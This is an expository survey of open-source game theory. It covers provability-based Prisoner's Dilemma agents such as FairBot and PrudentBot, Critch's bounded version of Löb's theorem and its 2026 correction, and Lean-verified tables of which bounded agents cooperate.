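The second result concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players independently choose whether to cooperate or defect. In *Intuitive cooperation*, a blog post on the result, each player gets two points if both cooperate and one if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets three points and the other gets none. Defecting earns a player one more point whatever the other does, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

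In the open-source version, the players are programs, and each receives the other's code before choosing. A program can then cooperate exactly when the opponent's code is identical to its own. Two copies cooperate, and no opponent can exploit the program. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz showed that it is an equilibrium for both players to submit this program, since neither gains by switching to another. But Critch calls the test fragile, because changing a single variable name would lead to defection. Running the opponent's program to see what it does fails when both programs try it, because each simulates the other simulating it and neither finishes.

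In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied FairBot, a program that cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. Since PA proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

Vladimir Slepnev had shown in an unpublished draft that two FairBots cooperate with each other. This result is less obvious, because each cooperates if it can prove that the other does, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. The two programs may have different code. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first".

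1. From the code of the first program, PA ⊢ □B → A.
2. From the code of the second, PA ⊢ □A → B.
3. A proof of A ∧ B yields a proof of A and a proof of B, so PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
4. Steps 1 to 3 give PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ A ∧ B.

Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs cooperate. They would still cooperate if they searched for proofs in different theories, as long as each theory proves everything that PA proves. The outcome is cooperation because FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. If each program instead defected when it found a proof that the other defects, and cooperated otherwise, the same five steps would show that both defect.

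In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 2*, Critch describes a program that defects if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates. IndignationBot defects against every opponent, even one that always cooperates. To see why, let p be the sentence "IndignationBot defects". A proof of p also proves the conditional, because p makes its first half false, and so leads IndignationBot to defect. PA therefore proves □p → p, and by Löb's theorem it proves p. This argument doesn't depend on what the opponent does.

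### Modal agents and PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so earns two points instead of the three it would earn by defecting. Barasz and colleagues argue that it should defect. A cold virus could also be said to cooperate with its host by not mutating into something deadlier, but people don't feel obliged to repay it by infecting their friends.

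They designed PrudentBot to take the extra point. It cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it, and PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent" proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects. Write X(Y) for "X cooperates with Y", and FB, PB and DB for the three programs. Then, for every opponent X, PA proves:

FB(X) ↔ □X(FB)

PB(X) ↔ □X(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DB))

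Both are modal agents, programs whose choice depends only on what PA can prove about how the opponent behaves towards the program itself or towards simpler modal agents. The formula for such a program mentions the opponent's behaviour only inside a □. The provability logic GL then determines how any two modal agents behave towards each other, regardless of how their code is written.

A method named after Saul Kripke computes the result. It uses worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and counts □φ as true in a world if φ is true in every lower-numbered world. No world is below world 0, so every □φ is true there, even □⊥. World 0 therefore resembles a nonstandard model in which some infinite number codes a "proof" of a contradiction. Because a modal agent's conditions refer to actions only inside boxes, what it does in one world depends only on the lower worlds, so the table can be filled in from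 left to right. The entries (C for cooperate, D for defect) eventually stop changing, and the value they settle on is what the program actually does.

| Program | Opponent | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | FairBot | C | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot | DefectBot | C | D | D | D | D |
| FairBot | CooperateBot | C | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot | PrudentBot | C | C | C | C | C |
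| PrudentBot | FairBot | C | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot | PrudentBot | C | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot | DefectBot | C | D | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot | CooperateBot | C | C | D | D | D |

The second row shows why PrudentBot needs the stronger theory. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA cannot prove that no such proof exists, because that would prove PA's consistency, so FairBot still cooperates in world 0. The added axiom, ¬□⊥, excludes world 0. If PrudentBot ran both searches in PA, it would defect against FairBot and itself.

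The check against DefectBot, or some other third party, is also necessary. Barasz and colleagues prove that if a modal agent considers only how the opponent treats it, and cooperates with FairBot, then it also cooperates with CooperateBot. Once PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot, it can prove that FairBot cooperates back, so the agent cannot tell FairBot from CooperateBot.

PrudentBot is not the best choice against every opponent. TrollBot cooperates only with programs that PA proves will cooperate with DefectBot, so CooperateBot earns two points against TrollBot and PrudentBot earns one. More generally, whenever two modal agents behave differently towards some modal agent, another modal agent cooperates with the first of the two and defects against the second.

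### The truncation doubt

No one could run these agents as programs. FairBot should defect against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates, but a search through all proofs would run forever. No other method works for every opponent either, because no program can decide, for every sentence, whether PA proves it.

The obvious fix is to limit the length of the proofs the programs search. Slepnev's earlier post *AI cooperation in practice* had considered programs with such limits and offered a tentative proof that they cooperate. In 2014 Barasz and colleagues stated that bounded variants of Löb's theorem were well known to logicians, and that with suitable limits all their own theorems would hold for programs that halt, but they did not work out the details.

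Critch doubted this in a 2015 series of blog posts. Some properties of infinite objects have no finite counterpart. For example, only an infinite set can be the same size as a proper part of itself. *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3* asks whether cooperation through Löb's theorem is another such property. Let p be the sentence "this FairBot cooperates with its copy", and let the program search only proofs of up to k = 10¹⁰⁰ symbols. Its code then gives only □_k p → p, but Löb's theorem requires □p → p. A longer proof of p would not make the program cooperate, because the program would never find it.

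The bounded implication is not enough by itself to prove p. PA proves □_k φ → φ for every sentence φ, so if p followed from this implication alone, PA would prove every falsehood, including 0 = S0. The limit can also make FairBot defect against its copy. A proof of p ends with p, so if p has 500 symbols, a FairBot that only searches proofs of up to 400 symbols cannot find one.

Still, a few lines about FairBot's code are enough to prove □_k p → p, and k appears in them only as a numeral, whereas for other sentences the proof can be much longer. When p is 0 = S0, the implication is a finite consistency statement, and the length of its shortest proof grows at least as fast as some fixed power of k. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch announced a proof that two FairBots cooperate when their limits are large enough. Pudlák's work on finite consistency was not quite enough for this,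 because the sentences about these programs often contain the proof limit itself.

This did not settle the matter for modal agents in general. A note added in April 2021 to the listing for the paper by Barasz and colleagues stated that bounded analogues of its results had not yet been proved, although Critch had already published one for FairBot. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) still uses the unbounded argument, deriving FairBot's cooperation from Löb's theorem without limiting the proof search.

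### Approving a successor with a limited search

For the Löbian obstacle, limiting the search helps. Suppose the successor acts only on PA proofs of at most n symbols. The parent now needs only bounded reflection:

for every action b, if Safe(b) has a proof of at most n symbols, then Safe(b).

Pudlák's construction with partial truth definitions gives a PA proof of this with length polynomial in n. One proof covers every action, so the parent can approve the successor without knowing what it will do. The parent and successor can both use PA, and neither has to accept a false theorem or reason about a mysterious constant.

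The drawback is the length of the approval. If PA proves even one action unsafe, the statement above implies that PA has no proof of a contradiction with up to roughly n symbols, so the lower bounds for finite consistency apply.

A parent with a search limit has to fit the approval within that limit. Suppose, for illustration, that approving a successor with limit n takes n² symbols. A parent limited to a trillion symbols could then approve a successor limited to a million, which could approve one limited to a thousand, which could approve one limited to 31. This is the descending sequence of theories again, with shrinking proof limits in place of weaker axioms. Approval may take far fewer than n² symbols. Pudlák's 1987 lower bound is smaller than n, so it leaves open whether an agent could approve a successor with the same limit.

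The parent also has to fix n in advance. It can approve a successor limited to a million symbols, or one that may choose any limit up to a million, but not one that may raise its limit whenever a problem is hard. Approving that last kind would require reflection for all n at once, which Löb's theorem rules out.

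## 2016 to 2026: Löb's theorem with bounded proofs

The code of a FairBot with a limited proof search lets PA prove only □_k p → p, which is not enough for Löb's theorem. In a 2016 preprint, Critch proved a version of the theorem for bounded proofs, which shows that two such FairBots cooperate once k is large enough. The journal version, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (Critch 2019), presents the result as one about systems with limited resources, such as theorem provers and formal verification software. In July 2026, Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis after an AI model found a gap in the published proof.

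### The theorem

Let p(k) be a formula with one free variable, such as "FairBot_k cooperates with its copy". Let f be a computable function that sets the limit on proof length. For FairBot_k, f(k) = k.

**Bounded Löb theorem.** Suppose f grows fast enough. If PA ⊢ ∀k (□_f(k) p(k) → p(k)), then there is a number k̂ such that PA ⊢ ∀k > k̂ p(k).

The premise requires a single PA proof that covers every k. Such a proof follows from FairBot's code, because the same short argument works for every k. PA then proves p(k) for every k above k̂, so the two copies cooperate.

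If the premise holds only from some k₁ on, we can redefine f(k) as 0 for k < k₁. No proof has 0 symbols, so the implication is then true for these values as well.

Löb's original theorem is the special case in which p is a formula φ that does not contain k. If PA proves □φ → φ, it also proves □_k φ → φ for all k at once, since a proof of at most k symbols is a proof. The bounded theorem then gives "for every k > k̂, φ", which is equivalent to φ.

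### What it costs to reason about proofs

The unbounded proof uses the derivability conditions D1 to D3. The bounded proof needs versions of them that also limit the length of the new proofs. Critch makes some assumptions about how efficient the formal system is, but does not fix a particular one.

Numerals have to be binary, so that writing k takes about lg k symbols, where lg is the base-2 logarithm. If PA proves ∀k φ(k) in N symbols, it can prove φ(k) for a particular k by adding that instance at the end of the proof. Critch bounds the total length by 2N + lg k plus a constant. Since N is the same for every k, the total is at most some constant times lg k.

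Proofs may also introduce abbreviations for long formulas. If A → B has a proof with a symbols and A has a proof with b symbols, abbreviations let us combine them into a proof of B with a + b symbols plus a constant, however long B is. The theorem would also hold without abbreviations, because every formula in its proof consists of a fixed text and a few copies of the numeral for k, so writing one out again adds at most a constant times lg k symbols.

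The third assumption concerns proofs about proofs. The proof expansion function E bounds the length of a proof that another proof exists. If φ has a proof of at most a symbols, then □_a φ has a proof of at most E(a) symbols, and PA can prove this general fact:

□_a φ → □_E(a) □_a φ

Friedman's lower bound for finite consistency used the same quantity under the name h. Critch expects E(a) to be at most a constant times a for theorem provers built to make checking easy. Known encodings turn a text into a number whose length is proportional to the text's. If each line of a proof records which earlier lines it uses, checking the proof only requires comparing strings, which takes time proportional to their length.

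This estimate may be optimistic for an ordinary logical calculus, because a formal proof that a check succeeds can be longer than the check. If E(a) were proportional to a, Friedman's argument would show that proving Con_PA(n) takes at least cn symbols for some constant c > 0. Pudlák's 1987 lower bound is weaker. It is n/(lg n)² up to a constant factor, which the argument gives if E(a) is about a(lg a)².

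We can now state what "fast enough" means. For every constant c, f(k) must exceed E(c lg k) once k is large enough.

| E(a) | f(k) must outgrow | Is f(k) = k enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 10a | lg k | yes |
| a² | (lg k)² | yes |
| 2ᵃ | every power of k | no |

FairBot_k is safe with any polynomial expansion. When k is a trillion, (lg k)² is only about 1,600.

The theorem is false if f(k) is smaller than lg k. Let p(k) be the false formula k = k + 1 and let f(k) be half of lg k. Any proof of p(k) contains the numeral for k, so it has more than f(k) symbols. PA can therefore prove that □_f(k) p(k) is false for every k, which implies the theorem's premise. The theorem would then imply that k = k + 1 for all large k.

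### The proof, with its lengths

The proof has the same ten steps as the unbounded one, but each □ now has a limit. Besides f, it uses two smaller limits, g and h, which also depend on k. Write ℓ for a constant times lg k, with the constant large enough for every use below. For all large k, the limits have to satisfy three inequalities:

- g is greater than ℓ.
- h is at least E(g).
- f is at least g + h + ℓ.

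If f(k) = k and E(a) = 10a, for example, we can take g = (lg k)² and h = (lg k)³.

1. The diagonal lemma also works for formulas with a free variable. It supplies a formula ψ(k) with PA ⊢ ∀k (ψ(k) ↔ (□_g ψ(k) → p(k))). The proof of this has some fixed number of symbols.
2. So for each k, the left-to-right half has a proof of at most ℓ symbols, and PA can prove this: PA ⊢ ∀k □_ℓ (ψ(k) → (□_g ψ(k) → p(k))).
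3. Combining that proof with a proof of ψ(k) gives PA ⊢ ∀k (□_g ψ(k) → □_a (□_g ψ(k) → p(k))), where a = g + ℓ.
4. Combining once more gives PA ⊢ ∀k (□_g ψ(k) → (□_h □_g ψ(k) → □_b p(k))), where b = g + h + ℓ.
5. A proof of at most g symbols can be verified in E(g) symbols, and h is at least E(g) for large k. So, from some k₁ on, PA proves □_g ψ(k) → □_h □_g ψ(k).
6. Since f is at least b for large k, steps 4 and 5 give PA ⊢ ∀k > k₁ (□_g ψ(k) → □_f p(k)), if we choose k₁ large enough.
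7. The premise of the theorem turns this into PA ⊢ ∀k > k₁ (□_g ψ(k) → p(k)).
8. By the right-to-left half of step 1, PA ⊢ ∀k > k₁ ψ(k).
9. Step 8 is a single proof with a fixed number of symbols, so each ψ(k) has a proof of at most ℓ symbols. This is less than g once k is large enough: PA ⊢ ∀k > k̂ □_g ψ(k).
10. Steps 7 and 9 give PA ⊢ ∀k > k̂ p(k).

The logarithm comes from the length of the numeral for k, which every proof about a particular k must contain. A proof of logarithmic length has to fit within g at step 9, the verification of a g-symbol proof has to fit within h at step 5, and all of this has to fit within f at step 6. So f must be larger than the expansion of a logarithmic length.

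We cannot fix the constant in ℓ before choosing g, because the length of the proof in step 8 depends on how g is defined. Critch therefore requires g to outgrow every multiple of lg k. It also helps to choose a g that is easy to calculate, since the verification in step 5 has to calculate g(k).

### A threshold with assumed constants

The theorem gives no value for k̂. To illustrate how large it could be, we can assume that f(k) = k, that verifying a proof multiplies its length by 10, and that each logarithmic term is at most a million times lg k. Nobody has measured these constants.

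We can then set g to 1,000,000 × lg k and h to ten times that. The remaining term ℓ takes another 1,000,000 × lg k. Step 6 requires the sum of all three to be at most k:

12,000,000 × lg k ≤ k

At k = 100 million, the left side is about 319 million, which exceeds the limit of k. The two sides are equal at k ≈ 340 million. At k = 1 billion, the left side is about 359 million, well within the limit.

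| Each logarithmic term | E(a) | k must exceed about |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × lg k | 10a | 2.1 × 10⁵ |
| 10⁶ × lg k | 10a | 3.4 × 10⁸ |
| 10⁹ × lg k | 10a | 4.7 × 10¹¹ |
| 10⁶ × lg k | a(lg a)² | 2.2 × 10¹⁰ |
| 10⁶ × lg k | 1,000a | 3.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| 10⁶ × lg k | a² | 2.6 × 10¹⁵ |

A proof of 340 million symbols would fit on any laptop, but there are far too many texts up to that length to search them all. With an alphabet of 16 symbols, the number of texts has about 409 million digits. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, call such a search finite but impractical, so they prove what the programs would do instead of running them.

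The threshold limits the length of the proofs that FairBot must be able to check, but not the time it needs to find one. A program that tried Löb's argument first could write the proof down almost directly, and checking it takes polynomial time. Gödel's question to von Neumann was whether some general method can find short proofs quickly.

### Why bounded reflection does not prove everything

The implication □_k φ → φ for one k is not always enough for Löb's argument, because PA proves it even when φ is the false statement 0 = S0. The premise of Critch's theorem is a single statement about every k. If p(k) is 0 = S0 and f(k) is k for every k, the premise is equivalent to ∀k ¬□_k (0 = S0). This is the consistency of PA, so PA does not prove it. PA does prove ¬□_k (0 = S0) for each particular k, but only with a separate proof for each.

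The length of the proof of reflection matters even for a single k. Suppose that, for a fixed k and sentence φ, □_k φ → φ has a proof of m symbols. We can run the ten steps with a sentence ψ equivalent to □_g ψ → φ. We leave out the terms for writing k and φ, which are small by comparison.

- The proof of ψ in step 8 includes the proof of reflection, so it has about m symbols.
- Step 9 requires the proof of ψ to fit into g, so g must be at least m.
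- Step 6 requires g + E(g) to be at most k.

The argument therefore works if m + E(m) is at most k, and it gives a proof of φ with about m + E(m) symbols. In other words, Löb's argument applies when reflection has a proof much shorter than the proofs it covers.

Suppose k is a trillion and E(a) = 10a. If □_k φ → φ has a proof of fewer than about 90 billion symbols, then PA proves φ. FairBot's implication easily meets this condition. Its proof can be short because it only describes what the program does after finding a proof and does not depend on whether PA's theorems are true.

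When φ is 0 = S0, reflection does depend on PA's reliability, because it amounts to the claim that PA has no proof of a contradiction with a trillion symbols or fewer. PA does not prove 0 = S0, so every proof of this claim must have more than about 90 billion symbols. If E(a) is a² instead, the bound is about a million symbols, as in Friedman's later argument. Critch's theorem and Friedman's lower bound thus come from the same calculation. A short proof of reflection yields a proof of φ, so if φ has no proof, reflection has no short proof.

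The same bound applies to an agent that wants to approve a successor, for any action b that PA does not prove safe. If E(a) = 10a, a proof that there is no mistaken proof of Safe(b) with up to a trillion symbols must be longer than about 90 billion symbols.

### Could the threshold be nonstandard?

Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, accepted that the theorem might be true but doubted that it applies to real programs. No first-order axioms can exclude nonstandard models, so a reasoner that uses PA cannot tell whether its numbers are the ordinary ones. Stevens restated the whole theorem as a claim about the elements of some nonstandard model, where k̂ might be larger than every ordinary number. FairBot_k could then need what looks to us like infinitely many steps to find its proof, and would defect at every k we could use.

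The objection puts the threshold in the wrong place. In Critch's theorem, "there is a number k̂" is outside the ⊢, so it is an ordinary mathematical claim about what PA proves. The sentence that PA proves contains k̂ as a numeral, and only ordinary numbers have numerals. The ten steps also show that k̂ is a point, such as 3.4 × 10⁸ in the worked example, beyond which certain inequalities hold.

Given such a k̂, one more line yields a PA proof of p(k) for, say, k = one billion. This proof is a finite text, and FairBot looks for it by going through finite texts, without using a model of PA.

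Stevens's worry would apply to a weaker theorem, in which PA proved only that some threshold exists: ∃x ∀k > x p(k). In a nonstandard model, that x could be nonstandard. But everything PA proves is true of the ordinary numbers, so an ordinary threshold would still exist, though PA might be unable to prove which numbers are large enough.

Stevens also states the theorem for proofs of at most k lines, whereas Critch measures length in symbols. FairBot could not search all proofs of at most k lines, because there are infinitely many.

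The worry is partly justified, because the theorem puts no upper limit on k̂. Even if k̂ is an ordinary number, it can be too large to be of any use.

### The gap found in 2026

Nonstandard models do cause a problem elsewhere in the argument. In 2016, Critch required f to be computable and to grow fast enough. But steps 5, 6 and 9 take place inside PA, so the inequalities between ℓ, g, h and f must be provable in PA, not just true.

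The theorem can fail without this condition. For example, let f(k) be k if no PA proof of at most k symbols derives a contradiction, and 0 otherwise. Let p(k) be Con_PA(k), which states that there is no such proof.

1. A finite search computes f(k). Since PA is consistent, f(k) is equal to k for every k, so f grows fast enough.
2. PA proves □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for all k by considering two cases. If Con_PA(k) is true, then so is p(k). If it is false, then f(k) is 0, and no proof has 0 symbols.
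3. The theorem would then give a k̂ such that PA proves Con_PA(k) for all k > k̂. PA would have proved its own consistency, which is impossible by Gödel's second theorem.

The proof fails at step 6, where PA would have to prove that f is at least g + h + ℓ for all large k. This would imply that f never drops to 0, so PA would again be proving its own consistency. In a nonstandard model where some infinite number codes a contradiction, f eventually drops to 0. If we instead define f(k) as k, PA can prove the inequality. The two definitions give the same function, but PA cannot prove that they do. Rosser's provability formula differs from □ in the same way.

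This appears to be the gap that Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, reports in his survey *Math for AI Safety* (2026). He does not spell out the problem, but he writes that the theorem requires "internal domination", which most naturally means that the theory must prove that f dominates the other terms.

The discovery was a by-product of the survey. In July 2026 an Anthropic model, Claude Fable, wrote about 200 pages of open problems for Levine in one night. He asked an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to check whether the problems were open and properly stated. While checking one about bounded versions of Löb's theorem, Sol found the gap in Critch's published proof and proposed a repair. Critch announced a corrected hypothesis on 28 July, more than seven years after the journal version appeared online.

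The correction should have little effect on FairBot, because FairBot's limit is f(k) = k, and PA can prove that k eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of any fixed power of lg k. It remains to check that a given formal system has an expansion function of the required kind and can prove that it does.

Researchers have since checked versions of the theorem by computer. Levine cites a 2026 workshop paper, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, for a proof in Lean that uses a logical calculus designed for the purpose. In November 2026 Duclaux and colleagues presented a Lean version for a standard calculus. Their theory is PA with two extra constants, for "cooperate" and "defect", and an axiom stating that one of them is 0 and the other 1. They measure proof length by counting every symbol in the derivation.

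This version removes a weakness of the earlier work, which assumed that its proof system was efficient. Duclaux and colleagues fix one system and add no axioms to Lean's own. AI agents based on Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of Lean, which also cover many other results about programs that read each other's code. Each proof is checked by Lean's kernel, a small program whose checks do not depend on the agents being right. The result for two FairBots holds for "every sufficiently large k", so the threshold is still unspecified.

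### How much longer is the proof of the conclusion?

The first open problem in Levine's survey, MAIS-01, concerns the length of proofs obtained from Löb's theorem. Suppose □P → P has a proof of k symbols, where □P means that P has a proof of any length. By Löb's theorem, P then has a proof too. The problem is to find the exact maximum length, in symbols, of P's shortest proof in terms of k and the length of P.

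The unbounded ten-step proof already gives an upper bound on the length of a proof of P. By step 8 it has produced a proof of ψ of about k symbols, plus terms that depend on the length of P. Step 9 verifies this proof, which takes about E(k) more symbols, so the proof of P has about k + E(k) symbols. If E(a) = 10a and k is a million, that is about 11 million symbols.

The answer also cannot be much smaller than k. If the shortest proof of a short sentence P has a million symbols, then □P → P has a proof only slightly longer, because it follows from P in a few lines of logic. If verification multiplies length by 10, the answer lies between roughly k and 11k for short sentences and large k. But this estimate leaves out terms that depend on P and on how the system codes proofs. These terms may be large, and they determine whether FairBot's threshold is in the thousands or the trillions.

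Levine writes that a polynomial upper bound with explicit constants for one standard system would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". As a first case involving a game, he proposes proving internal domination for a specific system and coding, then calculating a k̂ above which two copies of FairBot_k cooperate.

He also suggests programming a bounded proof search in a weak system, giving it two particular agents, and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate. Trying every text would soon become impractical, so the experiment would need either a very compact calculus or a search guided by a rough idea of the proof. Results for many pairs of agents could show whether k̂ grows polynomially with the length of the agents' descriptions.

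## 2016 to 2026: which bounded agents cooperate

The bounded Löb theorem was motivated by the match between FairBot_k and its copy. FairBot_k looks for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent cooperates, and the theorem shows that it cooperates with its copy once k is large enough. Since 2016, researchers have worked out what many other programs with limited searches do. Some matches remain unresolved because they depend on how short a proof of finite consistency can be.

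### FairBot at small and large limits

At k = 10, FairBot_k defects against every program, even CooperateBot, because no proof about its opponent fits in ten symbols. With a larger limit it cooperates with CooperateBot, and above the theorem's threshold it cooperates with a copy of itself.

No program can exploit FairBot_k, whatever the value of k, for the same reason that none can exploit the unlimited version. Two copies with a large k are therefore in equilibrium. If mutual cooperation earns two points and defecting against a cooperator earns three, a player who submits a different program can never get the three points.

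Critch considers an objection from causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it causes. If the two copies run in separate rooms and print their choices at the same moment, neither printout can affect the other, so each copy would seem to gain a point by printing "defect". Critch replies that no program can gain this point against FairBot, because a program that printed "defect" would have different code, and FairBot would find no proof that the program cooperates.

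### Different programs with different limits

The theorem also covers pairs of programs that share no code, even if they are in different programming languages. Let G be an increasing function. Critch calls a program A_k *G-fair* if, for every opponent B, PA proves

□_s (B cooperates with A_k) → A_k cooperates with B,

where s is k plus G(length of B's code). A proof that B cooperates is therefore enough to make A_k cooperate, provided it has at most s symbols. FairBot is G-fair if its search limit is s instead of k. CooperateBot is trivially G-fair, so being G-fair does not protect a program from exploitation.

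Agents need the extra allowance G to handle opponents with long source code. Suppose A's limit m has a trillion digits and B's limit n is one billion. Every sentence about A_m contains m, so without the allowance B_n could not consider any of them.

The size of G depends on how much work it takes to verify a proof. If this work is proportional to the proof's length, we can use the bounded Löb theorem with f(k) = (lg k)², and G(ℓ) must exceed 6ℓ². For an opponent with 1,000 symbols of code, G(ℓ) must exceed six million symbols. Critch's theorem states that, for any two G-fair programs A and B, there is a threshold r such that A_m and B_n cooperate whenever m and n both exceed r.

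1. Let p(k) be the sentence "for all m and n greater than k, A_m and B_n cooperate with each other".
2. Suppose p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols. Substituting particular values of m and n gives a proof that A_m cooperates with B_n. Its length is at most 4f(k) + 2 lg m + lg n, plus a constant.
3. For large k, this proof fits within B_n's limit. The constant and lg n together are less than n. The other terms are less than 6f(m), which the allowance covers because A_m's code contains the numeral for m.
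4. B_n is G-fair, so it cooperates with A_m. By the same reasoning, A_m cooperates with B_n, so p(k) is true.
5. PA can carry out steps 2 to 4 for all large k at once. This gives □_f(k) p(k) → p(k), and the bounded Löb theorem gives p(k) for every k above some threshold.

### Other rules for cooperating

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call FairBot_k DUPOC(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". They compare it with CUPOD(k), "cooperate unless proof of defection", which defects only if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent defects. CUPOD(10) cooperates even with DefectBot, since ten symbols are too few to prove that DefectBot defects. CUPOD(1,000,000,000) defects against DefectBot, because a hardworking undergraduate could write out the necessary proof in far less than a billion characters, which would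 fill about 200,000 pages.

Two copies of CUPOD(k) defect against each other once k is large enough, even though CUPOD seems more cooperative than FairBot because it never defects against a program that cooperates with it. If a proof of at most k symbols shows that CUPOD(k) defects against its copy, the program finds the proof and defects, so the bounded Löb theorem implies mutual defection for large k. With very small limits, two CUPODs cooperate and two FairBots defect, while large limits reverse both outcomes.

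Over several talks, Critch and colleagues informally polled about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty on whether FairBot would cooperate with its copy. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% wrongly predicted that the search would run out and FairBot would defect. In 2016 Critch wrote that he and all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had informally asked had got it wrong at first.

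CIMCIC(k), short for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation", cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols of the statement "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". When two copies play each other, a proof of at most k/2 symbols that both cooperate can be extended by a few lines into a proof of this conditional. For large k, the longer proof fits within k symbols, so both copies cooperate by the bounded Löb theorem with f(k) = k/2. The same argument shows that CIMCIC and FairBot cooperate with each other.

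DIMCID(k), short for "defect if my cooperation implies defection", searches for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch and colleagues wrote that it cooperates with CooperateBot, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that for large k it defects against every program. DIMCID is IndignationBot with a limited search, and Critch's argument about IndignationBot also applies to DIMCID when the bounded Löb theorem replaces Löb's theorem.

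The results also hold for probabilistic programs. A probabilistic FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. For large k and q of at least 0.5, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or q² if their random choices are independent. For q = 0.9, these figures are 80% and 81%. With independent choices at q = 0.9, each copy is exploited in 9% of games, cooperating while the other defects.

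### Proving that a search fails

Critch and colleagues conjectured that FairBot_k defects against CUPOD(k) while CUPOD(k) cooperates, but could not prove it. FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that CUPOD's proof search fails, and CUPOD defects only if it can prove that FairBot's fails.

Showing that a proof search fails can be harder than showing that it succeeds, which can be done by exhibiting the proof it finds. Duclaux and colleagues describe AntiBot, which searches for a proof of at most k symbols that AntiBot defects against its copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The sentence "AntiBot defects" works like the googolplex sentence, with k in place of the googolplex, so it is true but has no proof of at most k symbols.

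A proof that a search with limit k fails also yields Con_PA(n), the consistency of PA up to length n, for some n close to k. If PA had a contradiction slightly shorter than k symbols, it would prove every short sentence in at most k symbols, so a search for any such sentence would succeed. The lower bounds of Friedman and Pudlák do not rule out a proof of Con_PA(n) with fewer than k symbols, but nobody has found one.

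For FairBot and CUPOD, Duclaux and colleagues avoid the difficulty with a symmetry argument. Critch and colleagues had noticed that exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" almost turns each program into the other. But the proof system might treat the two actions differently, so one search could succeed where the other fails. Duclaux and colleagues therefore use a system whose axioms state that one action is 0 and the other is 1, without settling which is which. Exchanging the two constants throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length.

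1. FairBot searches for a proof that CUPOD cooperates with it.
2. CUPOD searches for a proof that FairBot defects against it. This sentence is the mirror image of the one in step 1.
3. So either both searches succeed or both fail.
4. If both succeeded, FairBot would cooperate with a program that defects, which is impossible.
5. So both fail. FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates, for every k.

Step 2 is technically difficult because sentences refer to programs by code numbers, and swapping the two constants does not change an ordinary numeral. Duclaux and colleagues instead name each program by a term that contains both constants, so swapping them turns FairBot's name into CUPOD's. In a system that fixes "cooperate" as 0 and "defect" as 1, the swap might lengthen a proof or make it invalid, so this argument does not settle the conjecture for such a system.

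Other matches lack this symmetry. Duclaux and colleagues also define a program that cooperates unless it proves, in at most k symbols, that its opponent's code is exactly CUPOD(k). This program cooperates with FairBot_k, but nobody knows whether FairBot_k cooperates in return, because FairBot_k would have to prove, in at most k symbols, that the program's search fails. If the program instead compared its opponent's code with CUPOD(k) directly, FairBot_k could prove with a short calculation that the program cooperates.

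PrudentBot faces the same problem when it has to prove that FairBot's search fails against DefectBot. The unlimited version uses the extra axiom "PA is consistent" for this proof. Duclaux and colleagues built a bounded version that runs both searches in one theory with limit k. It defects against CooperateBot, as intended. When it plays FairBot_k or its own copy, both agents cooperate if the necessary proof of failure fits within k symbols; otherwise both defect.

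In the framework of Duclaux and colleagues, all programs use the same theory, so they write that a bounded program can move only to a larger budget, not to a stronger system. Results on finite consistency suggest two other designs. The second search could have a limit of k raised to some fixed power, which leaves room for Pudlák's polynomial-length proofs. Or it could use PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent", where the proof's length grows only with the number of digits of k. In both designs PA can prove in advance that the second search succeeds, so the bounded Löb theorem should again give cooperation.

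The table lists outcomes for large k when both programs have the same limit. These outcomes follow from the results of Critch and colleagues and of Duclaux and colleagues. The first letter of each outcome is the action of the program on the left (C for cooperate, D for defect). Where a cell lists several outcomes, which one occurs depends on the open question about finite consistency.

| Program | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot_k | CUPOD | CIMCIC | DIMCID |
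|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot_k | CC | DD | CC | DC | CC | DD |
| CUPOD | CC | DD | CD | DD | CC, CD or DD | DD |
| CIMCIC | CC | DD | CC | CC, DC or DD | CC | DD |
| DIMCID | DC | DD | DD | DD | DD | DD |
| Bounded PrudentBot | DC | DD | CC or DD | DC or DD | CC or DD | DD |

### Verified outcomes and equilibria

*Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, the 2026 workshop paper, covers nine programs and the 45 matches between them, including each program against its copy. People wrote the original Lean proofs of all 45 outcomes, and an automated pipeline then reproved 40 of them without help. The larger library that Duclaux and colleagues presented in November has twelve programs and settles 69 of their 78 matches. The other nine depend on finite consistency.

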